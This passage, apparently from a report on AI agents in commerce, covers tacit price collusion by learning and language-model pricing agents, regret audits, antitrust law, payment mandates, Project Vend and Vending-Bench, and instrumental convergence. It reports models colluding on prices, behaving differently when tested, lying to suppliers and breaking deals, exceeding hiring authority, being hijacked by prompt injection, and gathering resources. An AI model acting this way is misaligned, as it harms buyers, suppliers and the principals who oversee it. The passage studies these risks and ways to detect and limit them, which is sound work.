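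Trading software can reach a similar result in financial markets. *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a study in which Dou, Goldstein and a colleague put agents trained by trial and error into simulated markets. The agents made excess profits by trading less aggressively than competition would require.

This happened in two ways. In some markets, agents traded cautiously until a large price swing triggered a burst of aggressive trading, which works like the punishment in the phone case example. In others, an agent that had once lost money on a risky trade never tried that strategy again, even when it would have been profitable. Since every agent had learned the same excessive caution, none of them took advantage of the others. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally looked for communication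 between traders, but these agents did not communicate.

### Evidence from real markets

Field evidence is less controlled, and most of it concerns older pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern. If the software had only cut costs or helped stations judge demand, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained.

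Lee summarises two other studies. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay found that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, all of them charge more.

*The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looked at firms across the economy. As Fish and colleagues report, the share of pricing jobs that are AI jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of collusion than the German study because it doesn't show whether a firm's gain depended on its rivals adopting AI too. Firms that were already becoming more profitable may also have been the ones that could afford to hire AI specialists.

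Language models have only recently started to set real prices. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies with generative AI pricing tools. Keppo and colleagues say these systems are too new to have produced enough public data to be useful, so all the percentages for language models come from simulated markets.

Higher margins don't prove collusion, because they can have other causes. Suppose new software reduces the cost of a phone case from $1 to $0.40 at both shops. The competitive price falls from $4 to $3.60, so buyers are better off, but the margin rises from $3 to $3.20. Or suppose costs stay at $1, but both shops had been charging $3.50 by mistake, and the software raises the price to the competitive level of $4. Buyers pay 50 cents more and margins rise by the same amount, but only because the old price was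 below the competitive level.

Prices can also rise when one shop reprices faster than another. If one shop changes its price once a day and the other responds within seconds, the slow shop knows that the fast shop will respond to any cut immediately. The slow shop's best price is then about $4.21, and the fast shop's best response is about $4.05. Both earn slightly more than $18 and buyers pay more, although each shop is choosing its most profitable price and neither is punishing the other.

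Even the German pattern could have more than one explanation. Two stations' programs may keep prices high because each predicts that the other would match a cut, or because both have stopped trying lower prices. Drivers pay the same either way, but a ban on retaliating against price cuts would help them only in the first case.

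## Detecting and preventing price coordination between agents

Before a shop starts using a pricing agent, a tester can cut one agent's price in simulation and see how a competing agent responds. Nobody can make a German petrol station cut its price for such a test. Once the agents are in use, a regulator or platform can check their prices against sales and costs.

### Testing a pricing agent

A full test has six steps:

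1. Estimate the competitive price from the seller's costs and from how sales respond to prices.
2. Run the agent with no competitor and check that it finds the most profitable price.
3. Run it against copies of itself and then against different agents, with two, three and more sellers.
4. Repeat the runs with different wordings of the prompt.
5. Force a competitor to cut its price for one round, and compare the agent's next prices with those in a run without the cut.
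6. After release, record prices, sales and costs, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.

In a simulation, the tester can calculate the competitive price exactly. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, does this for the market that Fish and colleagues used, where a seller's best price is

cost + 0.25 / (1 − the seller's share of customers)

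The 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to customers. With a cost of $1, each of two sellers does best by charging $1.47 when the other does the same. At that price, each serves about 47% of customers and the rest buy nothing. A real shop has to estimate its costs and demand, and errors in those estimates carry over to the competitive price. If a phone case in the earlier example costs $1.60 instead of $1, the competitive price is $4.40 instead of $4. A tester who assumed the $1 cost would mistake 40 cents of the price for overcharging.

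The run without a competitor shows whether the later results mean anything. Garra rejected one model, DeepSeek-V3, because it failed this test.

Test runs against other agents cover only a few of the possible combinations. With five models and four sellers, there are already 70 combinations, and the tester doesn't know what prompts real competitors use. Prompts can affect prices a great deal. Garra's agents charged $1.73 with Fish and colleagues' cautious prompt, which warns against undermining profitability, and $1.40 with their exploratory prompt, which encourages riskier experiments.

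Even harmless-sounding instructions can affect competition. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents decide how much of each of two products to make. When told to be efficient, the agents split the market after two rounds, each taking one product. When told to dominate the competitor, they took five rounds to specialise even partly. The runs lasted only ten rounds, too few to draw conclusions about any particular wording, but the results are a reason to test many wordings.

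The forced price cut is easy to misread because an agent that competes normally also responds to a cheaper rival. If one phone case shop cuts its price from $5.50 to $4, the other's most profitable price for that day falls by about 38 cents. The tester should therefore look for a larger cut than that, followed by a return to the high price. In Garra's runs, agents with the exploratory prompt followed a rival's price changes more closely than those with the cautious prompt, yet charged less than the competitive price on average. An agent that doesn't retaliate may still overcharge because it has stopped trying lower prices.

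Simulations cannot cover every situation an agent will meet. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, add that an agent could behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. They also point out that inspecting source code reveals little about how a neural network will behave. Reading a language model's written reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion either. *Faithful yet Collusive* found that how accurately a model's reasoning described its behaviour did not show whether the model was colluding.

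### Audits based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing the prices an agent charged. Their audit measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging other prices while its competitors' prices stayed the same. A phone case shop that charges $5.50 when its rival does too earns $20.25 a day. It could have earned $22.78 by charging $4.38, so its regret is $2.53 a day. When both shops charge the competitive price of $4, their regret is zero.

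A seller whose regret stays high day after day is passing up profitable price cuts. It may be avoiding retaliation, or it may never have tried a lower price, and the audit flags it in either case.

An audit can miss collusion if it compares a shop's earnings only with what the shop could have earned by charging the same price every day. Suppose busy and quiet days are equally common, and customers want four more cases than usual on busy days and four fewer on quiet days. Two colluding shops charge $7.50 on busy days and $3.50 on quiet days, and each earns $24.25 a day on average. If one of them had charged a fixed price, it could have averaged at most $23.77 a day, so this audit would miss the collusion.

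Hartline and colleagues therefore use calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement for each price. The shop would have earned $5.28 more on each busy day if it had charged $5.88 instead of $7.50, and $0.78 more on each quiet day if it had charged $2.88 instead of $3.50.

To calculate regret, the auditor needs to know what the shop would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The original audit requires the shop to charge every possible price occasionally, with a known probability. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and makes the assumption least favorable to the shop about untested prices. For example, a shop that sold six cases at $4 could not have sold more than six at $4.50 that day, so the auditor assumes it would have sold six. If that assumption is unfair, the shop can correct it by trying the higher price.

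A seller can also pass the audit by exaggerating its costs. If the auditor believes a phone case costs the shop $3.25 instead of $1, then $5.50 is the shop's best price against a rival at $5.50, and its regret appears to be zero. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that Q-learning agents charging high prices could pass when the auditor allowed for costs far above the real ones. An auditor therefore needs invoices or industry figures as well as prices and sales.

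### When prices look normal

High prices can have innocent causes, such as higher costs, and bids that look normal can hide coordination that harms the other side of the market. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the second problem in auctions. Suppose two bidders each bid between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages about 67 cents. If they always bid the same amount, it averages only 50 cents. Each bidder's record looks the same in both cases, so an auditor who examines bidders one at a time can't detect the loss, even with unlimited data.

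Agents can coordinate prices without an agreement. Xu and colleagues ran agents based on 20 models in simulated auctions. Agents that shared a model, unlike those with different models, had a slight tendency to bid high or low together, even after the researchers accounted for the information every bidder had.

An auditor could look for coordination by comparing bidders, but honest bidders also move together when they respond to the same news. In data from a real market, Xu and colleagues found so much of this correlation that only very strong coordination would stand out. They suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead. In that market, 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 operators.

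### A warning, a penalty and an extra seller

Garra tested three remedies in a simulated market with two sellers, both run by DeepSeek-V3.1:

- A warning in the prompt told the agents that the market was monitored.
- A penalty reduced the profit reported to each agent by its expected damages, which are the probability of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharge. If the probability was 10% and the overcharge had reached $20, the agent saw $2 less profit. The agents were not told about the penalty.
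- A third seller entered the market and charged random prices around $1.47.

The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

| Remedy | Cautious prompt | Exploratory prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Penalty | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Extra seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

With the cautious prompt, the warning removed a little over half of the overcharge and the penalty removed about 86%. Six of the seven runs with the warning still ended above the competitive price, compared with three of the seven with the penalty. The exact percentages mean little because the results come from a single model and only seven runs for each combination of prompt and remedy.

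The penalty makes high prices less profitable, and it grows with the harm. Garra cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel settles on, while damages that rise with the overcharge lower it. But Garra's penalty was calculated from the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

The extra seller had the largest effect, although 9 cents of the fall in price came from the lower competitive price in a market with three sellers. The agents charged even less than that competitive price, which may be unsustainable for real firms. When Keppo and colleagues added a third copy of the same patient agent to their market, the price rose, so a third seller doesn't always help. Garra's extra seller chose prices at random, so it could not learn to keep them high. A regulator can't easily create such a seller, but it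 can make entry easier for independent firms.

### What platforms can do

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest proposed that online marketplaces reward price cuts by showing cheaper sellers more prominently. Keppo and colleagues note that the proposal was designed for Q-learning agents.

In the phone case example, a shop that cuts its price to $4 while its rival stays at $5.50 earns $22.50 that day. If the marketplace listed the cheaper shop first, and this won the shop two more of its rival's customers, the shop would earn $28.50. The high price would then hold only if both shops valued tomorrow's profit at least 79% as much as today's, up from 50% without the listing change.

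Most firms are still patient enough to meet that condition. The marketplace could also let the first shop to cut its price keep the top position after the other matches it. If that shop keeps the two extra customers, it earns $24 a day at $4, which is more than the $20.25 it earned at the high price. Even a very patient shop would then gain by cutting its price.

A marketplace may not want to do this. The two shops together take $49.50 a day at the high price and $48 at the competitive one, so a marketplace that charges a percentage of sales earns slightly more when they collude. The marketplace would also have to rank sellers by total price, including delivery, or sellers would move part of their price into fees.

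### Limits on shared data and suppliers

Another approach is to limit the data that competing sellers' agents share. Keppo and colleagues argue that their experiments support such limits, since prices fell when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. But in most shops those prices would be public, so a ban on sharing confidential data would not hide them. Fish and colleagues' agents also kept prices high without any confidential data from their rivals.

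A regulator could also stop competitors from using the same pricing supplier. This would address the risk that every seller gets the same advice from one model, but it could leave small shops with few affordable tools. It also might not lower prices, since some simulated markets that mixed different companies' models were highly collusive. Limits on sharing confidential data are easier to justify, because competitors rarely have a good reason to see one another's private records.

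### Why antitrust law usually requires an agreement

The main US law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, targets agreements between firms. According to Hartline, Long and Zhang, courts in the 1930s and 1940s sometimes found illegal collusion without explicit communication, but later decisions require more evidence of an agreement. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

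One reason is that a court would struggle to order a remedy. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could tell a firm to set its prices without considering how competitors would react. Courts can infer an agreement from similar prices, but only with additional evidence that the firms did not act independently. So if two shops' agents separately learned to charge $5.50, the shops probably would not have broken the Sherman Act.

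An agreement to use software to keep prices high is illegal. In a 2016 British case, two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

### The RealPage settlements

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that it and its customers had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and use the software to align rents. The government could challenge the landlords' contracts with RealPage, but if agents learned to collude on their own, there would be no such agreements to challenge.

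The two sides settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the main terms:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own records and public information.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in effect.
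- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. If the software limits how far rents can fall, it must apply the same limit to increases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The RealPage settlement restricts the exchange of confidential data but still allows competing landlords to use the same software. If two neighbouring landlords both use RealPage, the software can no longer use one building's current vacancies to recommend a rent for the other, though it can still use both landlords' advertised rents.

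RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active in May, according to WSOC-TV. Renters also brought a class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A court has approved settlements in that case, according to a filing of 15 October cited in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The defendants who settled deny the allegations, and these settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents unlawfully.

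### New state laws

California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, by Cleary Gottlieb, explains that the law considers a pricing algorithm "common" if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing another person into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Greenberg Traurig notes that the law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to define it.

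The law also makes it easier to start a case. Plaintiffs must show that an agreement is plausible, but they no longer have to present facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help buyers who suspect an agreement but can't yet see the sellers' records. The law probably doesn't cover two shops whose agents arrived at high prices without an agreement or coercion.

New York and Connecticut focus on housing. New York bans landlords from using software that analyses other property managers' information to set rents, while Connecticut's ban covers competitors' nonpublic information, according to Mondaq. Connecticut's penalties reach $100,000 for an individual and $1 million for a corporation (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

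In September 2026 California passed another law, which lets the state attorney general and district attorneys sue individual businesses over anticompetitive conduct (CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026)). A case against a single firm doesn't depend on an agreement, but it's unclear whether courts would apply this law to a pricing agent that merely follows its competitors.

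### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, says in *AI and collusion* (2026) that firms may break the law by exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, even if they never contact each other. In the CMA's view, the law covers agents that merely react predictably to one another only if there is an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination.

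The CMA can also investigate a whole market, and may be able to remedy coordination without proving that the firms reached an understanding. This power matters more for tacit collusion, because it could allow the CMA to act against two petrol stations whose agents had independently learned to keep prices high.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and firms that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their annual turnover. It advises businesses to test different prompts and to consider explicitly instructing their agents not to collude.

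EU law also prohibits agreements and concerted practices, but lets firms adapt independently to competitors' prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a firm can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. Sharing sensitive data through a common pricing tool can be unlawful.

### The case against strict rules

Pricing software can help buyers. The CMA notes that it can reduce firms' costs, make it easier for new competitors to enter and help prices respond to changes in supply and demand. Hartline, Wang and Zhang criticise San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting because it also prohibits software that would increase competition.

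A ban on responding to competitors' prices could block useful price cuts. If one phone case shop cut its price from $5.50 to $4, the other would have to keep charging $5.50, and its remaining customers would pay $1.50 more than if it had matched the cut. A regret audit avoids this problem because it allows any response that is profitable in its own right.

Another objection is that coordination may break down even without rules. Keppo and colleagues found smaller overcharges when agents differed in patience or data, and they expect such differences to be common in real markets. But the overcharges often shrank without disappearing. These differences are therefore a reason to investigate before imposing strict rules, but they don't make monitoring unnecessary.

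Audits also cost money, and a small shop may not have the records they require. A regulator could start with markets where a few sellers watch one another's prices and buyers have nowhere else to buy. A town with two petrol stations would come before a website with fifty independent phone case sellers, unless most of the fifty get their prices from the same supplier.

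## Setting an agent's budget and spending authority

Pricing rules protect buyers from other people's agents, but buyers can also lose money through their own agent if it picks the wrong item, pays a fraudster or spends more than they intended. A buyer who types "spend up to $100" into a chat relies on the agent to obey. The limit is much more reliable if the shop and the payment provider can check it themselves.

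### One purchase, from instruction to receipt

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for such checks. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, says Google has donated AP2 to it and that one of its working groups, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing payment standards for agents. Version 0.2 of AP2 covers purchases an agent makes while the user is away.

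Suppose a nurse wants running shoes in red or blue, for at most $100, from either of two shops, by Friday. AP2 records this mandate in signed digital files, which it also calls mandates:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the other sets the highest price, the permitted payees and the expiry. Both name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other software can use them.
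2. A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the nurse these terms. The nurse approves them with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
3. The agent finds a blue pair for $89. The shop prepares the order and signs it.
4. The agent fills in two "closed" mandates for this exact order and signs them with its own key.
5. The nurse's digital wallet checks the payment mandates. If the price and the shop fit the terms, it releases a payment credential for this order.
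6. The agent sends the credential and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the order hasn't changed and that the nurse's list includes these shoes.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order and takes the $89.
8. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts that refer to the closed mandates.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do all this checking because it treats the agent as a possible attacker and assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. A hijacked agent could still pay $99 for shoes that the other shop sells for $70, but it could not spend $400 or pay an unknown shop.

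AP2 relies mainly on expiry to end an agent's authority. It recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. Agent software should also let users manage their active mandates, but AP2 makes this optional for wallets and other outside services. If the nurse changes their mind on Wednesday and the agent doesn't respond, the surest remedy may be to remove the card from the wallet.

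### A card network and a stablecoin scheme

Visa runs a similar scheme for its own cards. A customer adds a card once, and Visa gives the agent a substitute card number tied to that agent. The customer also sets up a passkey, a login bound to their device, and uses it to approve purchase instructions. Visa keeps a registry of agents and checks an agent's signature before releasing payment details. Visa admits only agents it has registered, whereas AP2 is designed to contain any agent, trustworthy or not, and lets shops decide which agents to deal with.

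The agent can withdraw a purchase instruction by sending a cancellation request, according to Bank of America's guide to the scheme. That works if the customer no longer wants the shoes, but a customer who no longer trusts the agent would do better to ask the bank to block the substitute card number.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft standard, gives each signed file its own lifetime. The user's limits last between a day and 30 days, and the agent's final order lasts about five minutes, so a thief who copies the order has little time to use it. Software can enforce the amount and the seller, but details such as colour and size are only informational, so an order for shoes in the wrong colour might pass.

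Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The *Security model* of Covenant, a small project, describes how a user signs an expiry date and a total budget in the stablecoin USDC. A program on the blockchain rejects any payment that breaks either limit, whatever the agent or Covenant's server does. This is a firmer limit than a wallet company's promise to check payments, but the program can't verify that the purchased goods were delivered.

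### Choosing the limits

| Limit | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Caps the principal's overall loss | The agent can spend it all in a minute |
| Per purchase | Stops a single large mistake | Many small purchases still add up |
| Per day | Gives the principal time to notice a problem | Blocks a sensible large purchase, such as a flight |
| Permitted sellers | Keeps money away from fraudsters | Shuts out new and cheaper shops |
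| Permitted goods | Stops a hijacked agent from buying gift cards | Hard to write for an open-ended errand |
| Expiry | Ends permissions the principal has forgotten | Can interrupt a long task |
| Approval above a set amount | Puts a person in front of the costliest decisions | The agent can split one purchase into several |

The limits work best together. Suppose a household gives its agent $200 a month, with at most $50 per purchase and $60 per day. If somebody hijacks the agent and the household notices the next morning, it has lost at most $60. With only the monthly total, it could have lost all $200.

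AP2's standard conditions include most of these limits, but not a daily spending cap or a threshold above which the user must approve a purchase. A developer can approximate a daily cap by allowing one purchase a day of up to $60. The maximum price also works as an approval threshold, since anything more expensive needs a new mandate from the user. Developers can add their own conditions, but a shop or wallet that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, so unusual limits may block legitimate purchases.

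A spending limit also says nothing about what an agent may keep afterwards, such as store credit or an account it has opened.

### Two purchases at the same moment

Suppose an agent has $200 left and submits two $150 purchases at once. The system checks each purchase against the $200 balance before deducting the other, so it approves both and the agent spends $300.

AP2's budget rule blocks any purchase that would bring total spending above the limit. But it updates the total only after approving a purchase, so two simultaneous checks can both pass unless the provider handles them one at a time. To prevent this, AP2 relies mostly on the agent's own software, which must not sign a second, overlapping order under a mandate unless it holds a receipt rejecting the first. Wallets and payment processors are allowed, but not required, to refuse overlapping orders.

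Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, proposes a stricter method. The document is one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and has no official standing yet. A shared ledger keeps three figures and calculates

remaining = total − spent − reserved

With the two $150 purchases, it works like this:

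1. The ledger checks the first purchase and reserves $150 in a single step, leaving $50.
2. The second purchase asks for $150, and the ledger refuses it.
3. Just before payment of the first, the ledger checks that nobody has revoked the agent's authority, then moves the $150 from reserved to spent.
4. If it can prove that the payment never started, it makes the $150 available again. If the connection drops and nobody can tell whether the payment went through, the money stays spent.

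The last rule can leave an honest agent $150 short because of a purchase that failed. Schrock accepts this because returning the money too early would let the agent spend it twice. For the same reason, an agent that gets no reply must check what happened to the original purchase before trying again.

### Sub-agents and compute

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. If a travel-booking agent with a $200 limit starts three sub-agents for trains, meals and museum tickets, and each inherits the full limit, they can spend $600 in total, even though every purchase is within the limit its seller sees.

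Schrock's ledger treats delegation as a transfer. If a main agent with $200 gives its three sub-agents $80, $70 and $50, it has nothing left to spend itself. With fixed shares, though, the sub-agent with $50 can't buy a $60 museum pass even if the one with $80 has spent nothing. Letting all three draw on the same $200 avoids this, but the quickest may spend money the others need. Either way, all payments have to go through the same ledger, because reconciling separate ledgers later reveals overspending only after it has happened. AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation between agents, so developers have to build this accounting themselves.

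The main agent may have already passed money to sub-agents when its authority is revoked, so Schrock makes the issuer choose in advance what happens to that money. Under "direct" revocation, existing sub-agents keep their shares, so one that is halfway through booking a train can finish. Under "cascade" revocation, all sub-agents stop making new purchases. Cascade is safer if somebody may have hijacked the main agent, since its sub-agents could be following the hijacker's instructions.

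The same accounting works for compute. Suppose a principal allows a job 1 million tokens, and four sub-agents each want to make a model call that could use up to 300,000. If all four check the balance before any usage is deducted, they can all start and use up to 1.2 million. If the ledger reserves each call's maximum before it starts, only three can start, leaving 100,000 tokens. When the first call finishes after using 220,000 tokens and the second after 180,000, their unused 80,000 and 120,000 bring the balance to 300,000, and the fourth call can start.

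The reservation should be a hard cap on the call, because models tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use. When the principal pays for both compute and purchases, a single budget should cover them. With separate budgets, an agent with a strict $100 limit on shoes could spend $30 on tokens to find a pair $5 cheaper.

### Project Vend

Limits on purchases don't protect an agent's owner from bad sales. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, and staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

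In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. By the end, few weeks ended in a loss, and Claudius was running machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It could now see what it had paid for each item, research suppliers with a browser and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase.

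One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the new agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. This is a reason for caution about having one agent approve another's spending.

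Customers could still manipulate the shop. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law prohibits such deals. Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire. An employee also persuaded it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a human employee held the post.

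Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also tested the system. Their agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. A list of permitted goods would have stopped all three orders, but it would also have made the shop somewhat less appealing.

The project doesn't show how much each control contributed. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and staff were also growing tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

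### Newer tests in simulation

Andon Labs, which set up the office shop with Anthropic, also runs a simulated version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, handling orders, prices and suppliers who may try to cheat it, and its score is the average of five runs.

In a simulation reported in summer 2026, three AI models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

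Newer models don't always behave better. Andon Labs found in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 was less deceptive than earlier models, but that Claude Fable 5 regressed.

The office shopkeeper's weakness was giving in to customers, while Opus 5 made money partly by deceiving others. A budget limits how much a gullible agent can spend, but it doesn't stop an agent from lying to suppliers or agreeing to fix prices. A business agent's mandate therefore also needs rules of conduct, and someone has to read a sample of its emails.

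### Who pays when an agent overspends

If the travel agent's three sub-agents spend $600 when their principal meant them to spend $200 in total, contract law partly determines who bears the extra $400. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviews the deal. A court would probably hold the principal to a purchase if the seller had no way of knowing about the limit, so an instruction in a private chat offers little protection. A seller that accepts an order above a signed limit is in a weaker position, because it could have checked. Here, each seller saw a $200 limit and stayed within it, so the loss would probably fall on the principal, who might have a claim against the agent's developer if the terms of service allow one.

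Payment rules may not help much either. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Debit card rules are stricter on the customer. A cardholder who lends a debit card to a relative is fully liable if the relative spends more than agreed, until the cardholder tells the bank that the relative may no longer use it. In the UK, a customer usually bears at most £35 of an unauthorised payment, but approving an open mandate may count as consent to any purchase that fits it.

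These rules were written with people in mind, and it is unclear how far they apply to software. If a court treats the agent like a relative who borrowed the card, the customer pays for the agent's overspending. If a thief steals the card details from the agent, the bank should bear most or all of the loss, provided the customer reports it promptly, because the thief never had permission to use the card.

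Signed mandates make such disputes easier to judge, since a card network can compare what the user approved with what the agent ordered. They don't determine who pays, though, because AP2 supplies the evidence but leaves liability to the payment networks, and Mastercard's draft doesn't cover dispute resolution. There is usually no bank or card network to reverse a stablecoin payment, so the budget cap is the main protection.

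### How often a person should approve

Only 14% of consumers in an April 2026 survey trusted AI to buy things without direct verification, according to Forkast. But people who are asked to approve every small purchase will soon approve them all without reading the requests, so the check no longer protects them.

Suppose an agent makes 90 purchases of $10 and ten of $100 in a month, and 2% of the purchases of each size are mistakes. The expected loss is $38, of which $20 comes from the ten large purchases. If the agent asks about everything and its principal properly reads one request in five, the principal catches about $7.60 of mistakes. If it asks only about purchases above $50 and the principal properly reads nine of those ten requests, the principal catches about $18 of mistakes. Asking about everything would catch more only if the principal properly read at least 48 of the 100 requests.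 These reading rates are invented, but a provider could measure its customers' rates by occasionally sending a test request with an obvious error.

An approval threshold should apply to the total an agent spends with one seller in a day, not to each order. Otherwise, an agent could buy $120 of goods in three $40 orders without reaching a $50 threshold. A first payment to a new seller, or a payment for something the buyer can't return, may need approval at any price. Approval requests should show the seller, item and price as the payment system recorded them, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

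For cheap and returnable goods, a small budget can replace approval. The agents in Project Deal closed every deal without asking, and each participant had only $100 at stake. But a company that relies on a budget shouldn't tell its auditors that a person approved each purchase because, as Schrock points out, a signed budget shows only that someone authorised a class of purchases.

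## Preventing agents from accumulating resources beyond their mandate

An agent can respect every spending limit and still end up with far more than its principal meant it to have. Suppose a shop agent starts with $1,000 and earns $50 a day after costs. After a year it holds $19,250. A fraudster who takes over the agent can then access all of that money, and so can the agent if it exceeds its mandate.

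### Ceilings and the return of surplus

The simplest remedy is to send everything above the float back to the principal. If the payment provider does this every evening, the agent holds at most $1,050 during the day and $1,000 overnight. With a weekly transfer, the agent holds up to $1,350. The provider should make the transfer itself, because an agent that controls the transfer can skip it.

A rule about cash doesn't cover other assets. Suppose the agent puts $30 of each day's $50 into prepaid cloud credits and returns the other $20. Its cash is back at $1,000 every night, but after a year it has $10,950 in credits, enough to rent a chip for 5,475 hours at $2 an hour. A ceiling therefore has to cover everything the agent could spend, sell or run, including credits, gift cards, unsold stock and money customers owe it. Compute needs two separate ceilings, one on how many chips the agent may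 run at once and one on how many chip-hours it may store up.

Ceilings can interfere with legitimate work. An agent running a shop that needs $3,000 of stock before Christmas has to ask its principal for a temporary increase. If the principal judges the agent by the size of the shop, the agent also has a reason to spend the surplus before the evening transfer.

A ceiling doesn't limit losses either. If the provider tops the float back up to $1,000 every morning, a shop that loses $50 a day costs its principal $18,250 in a year, and its balance never looks unusual. The mandate should also limit total top-ups.

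### Why many goals could favour gathering resources

The $19,250 builds up without any motive, because nobody wrote a rule to send it back. Some researchers expect capable agents to gather resources on purpose, whatever their final goals. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent that runs a bookshop and one that looks for new medicines have different goals, but more money and compute could help both. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such widely useful things, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

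A limited version of the claim is easy to prove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares two sets of plans, where the larger set contains every plan in the smaller one. If the extra plans cost nothing to obtain and the old ones stay as good as before, then

best result from the larger set ≥ best result from the smaller set

With $5,000, the bookshop agent can carry out every plan it could with $1,000 and some others too, so its best plan can't be worse. But in practice, the agent often can't get more money and still keep all its old plans. Getting the other $4,000 takes time, and a principal who notices that the money is missing may switch the agent off, leaving it unable to carry out any plan.

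Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the formula, which in words is

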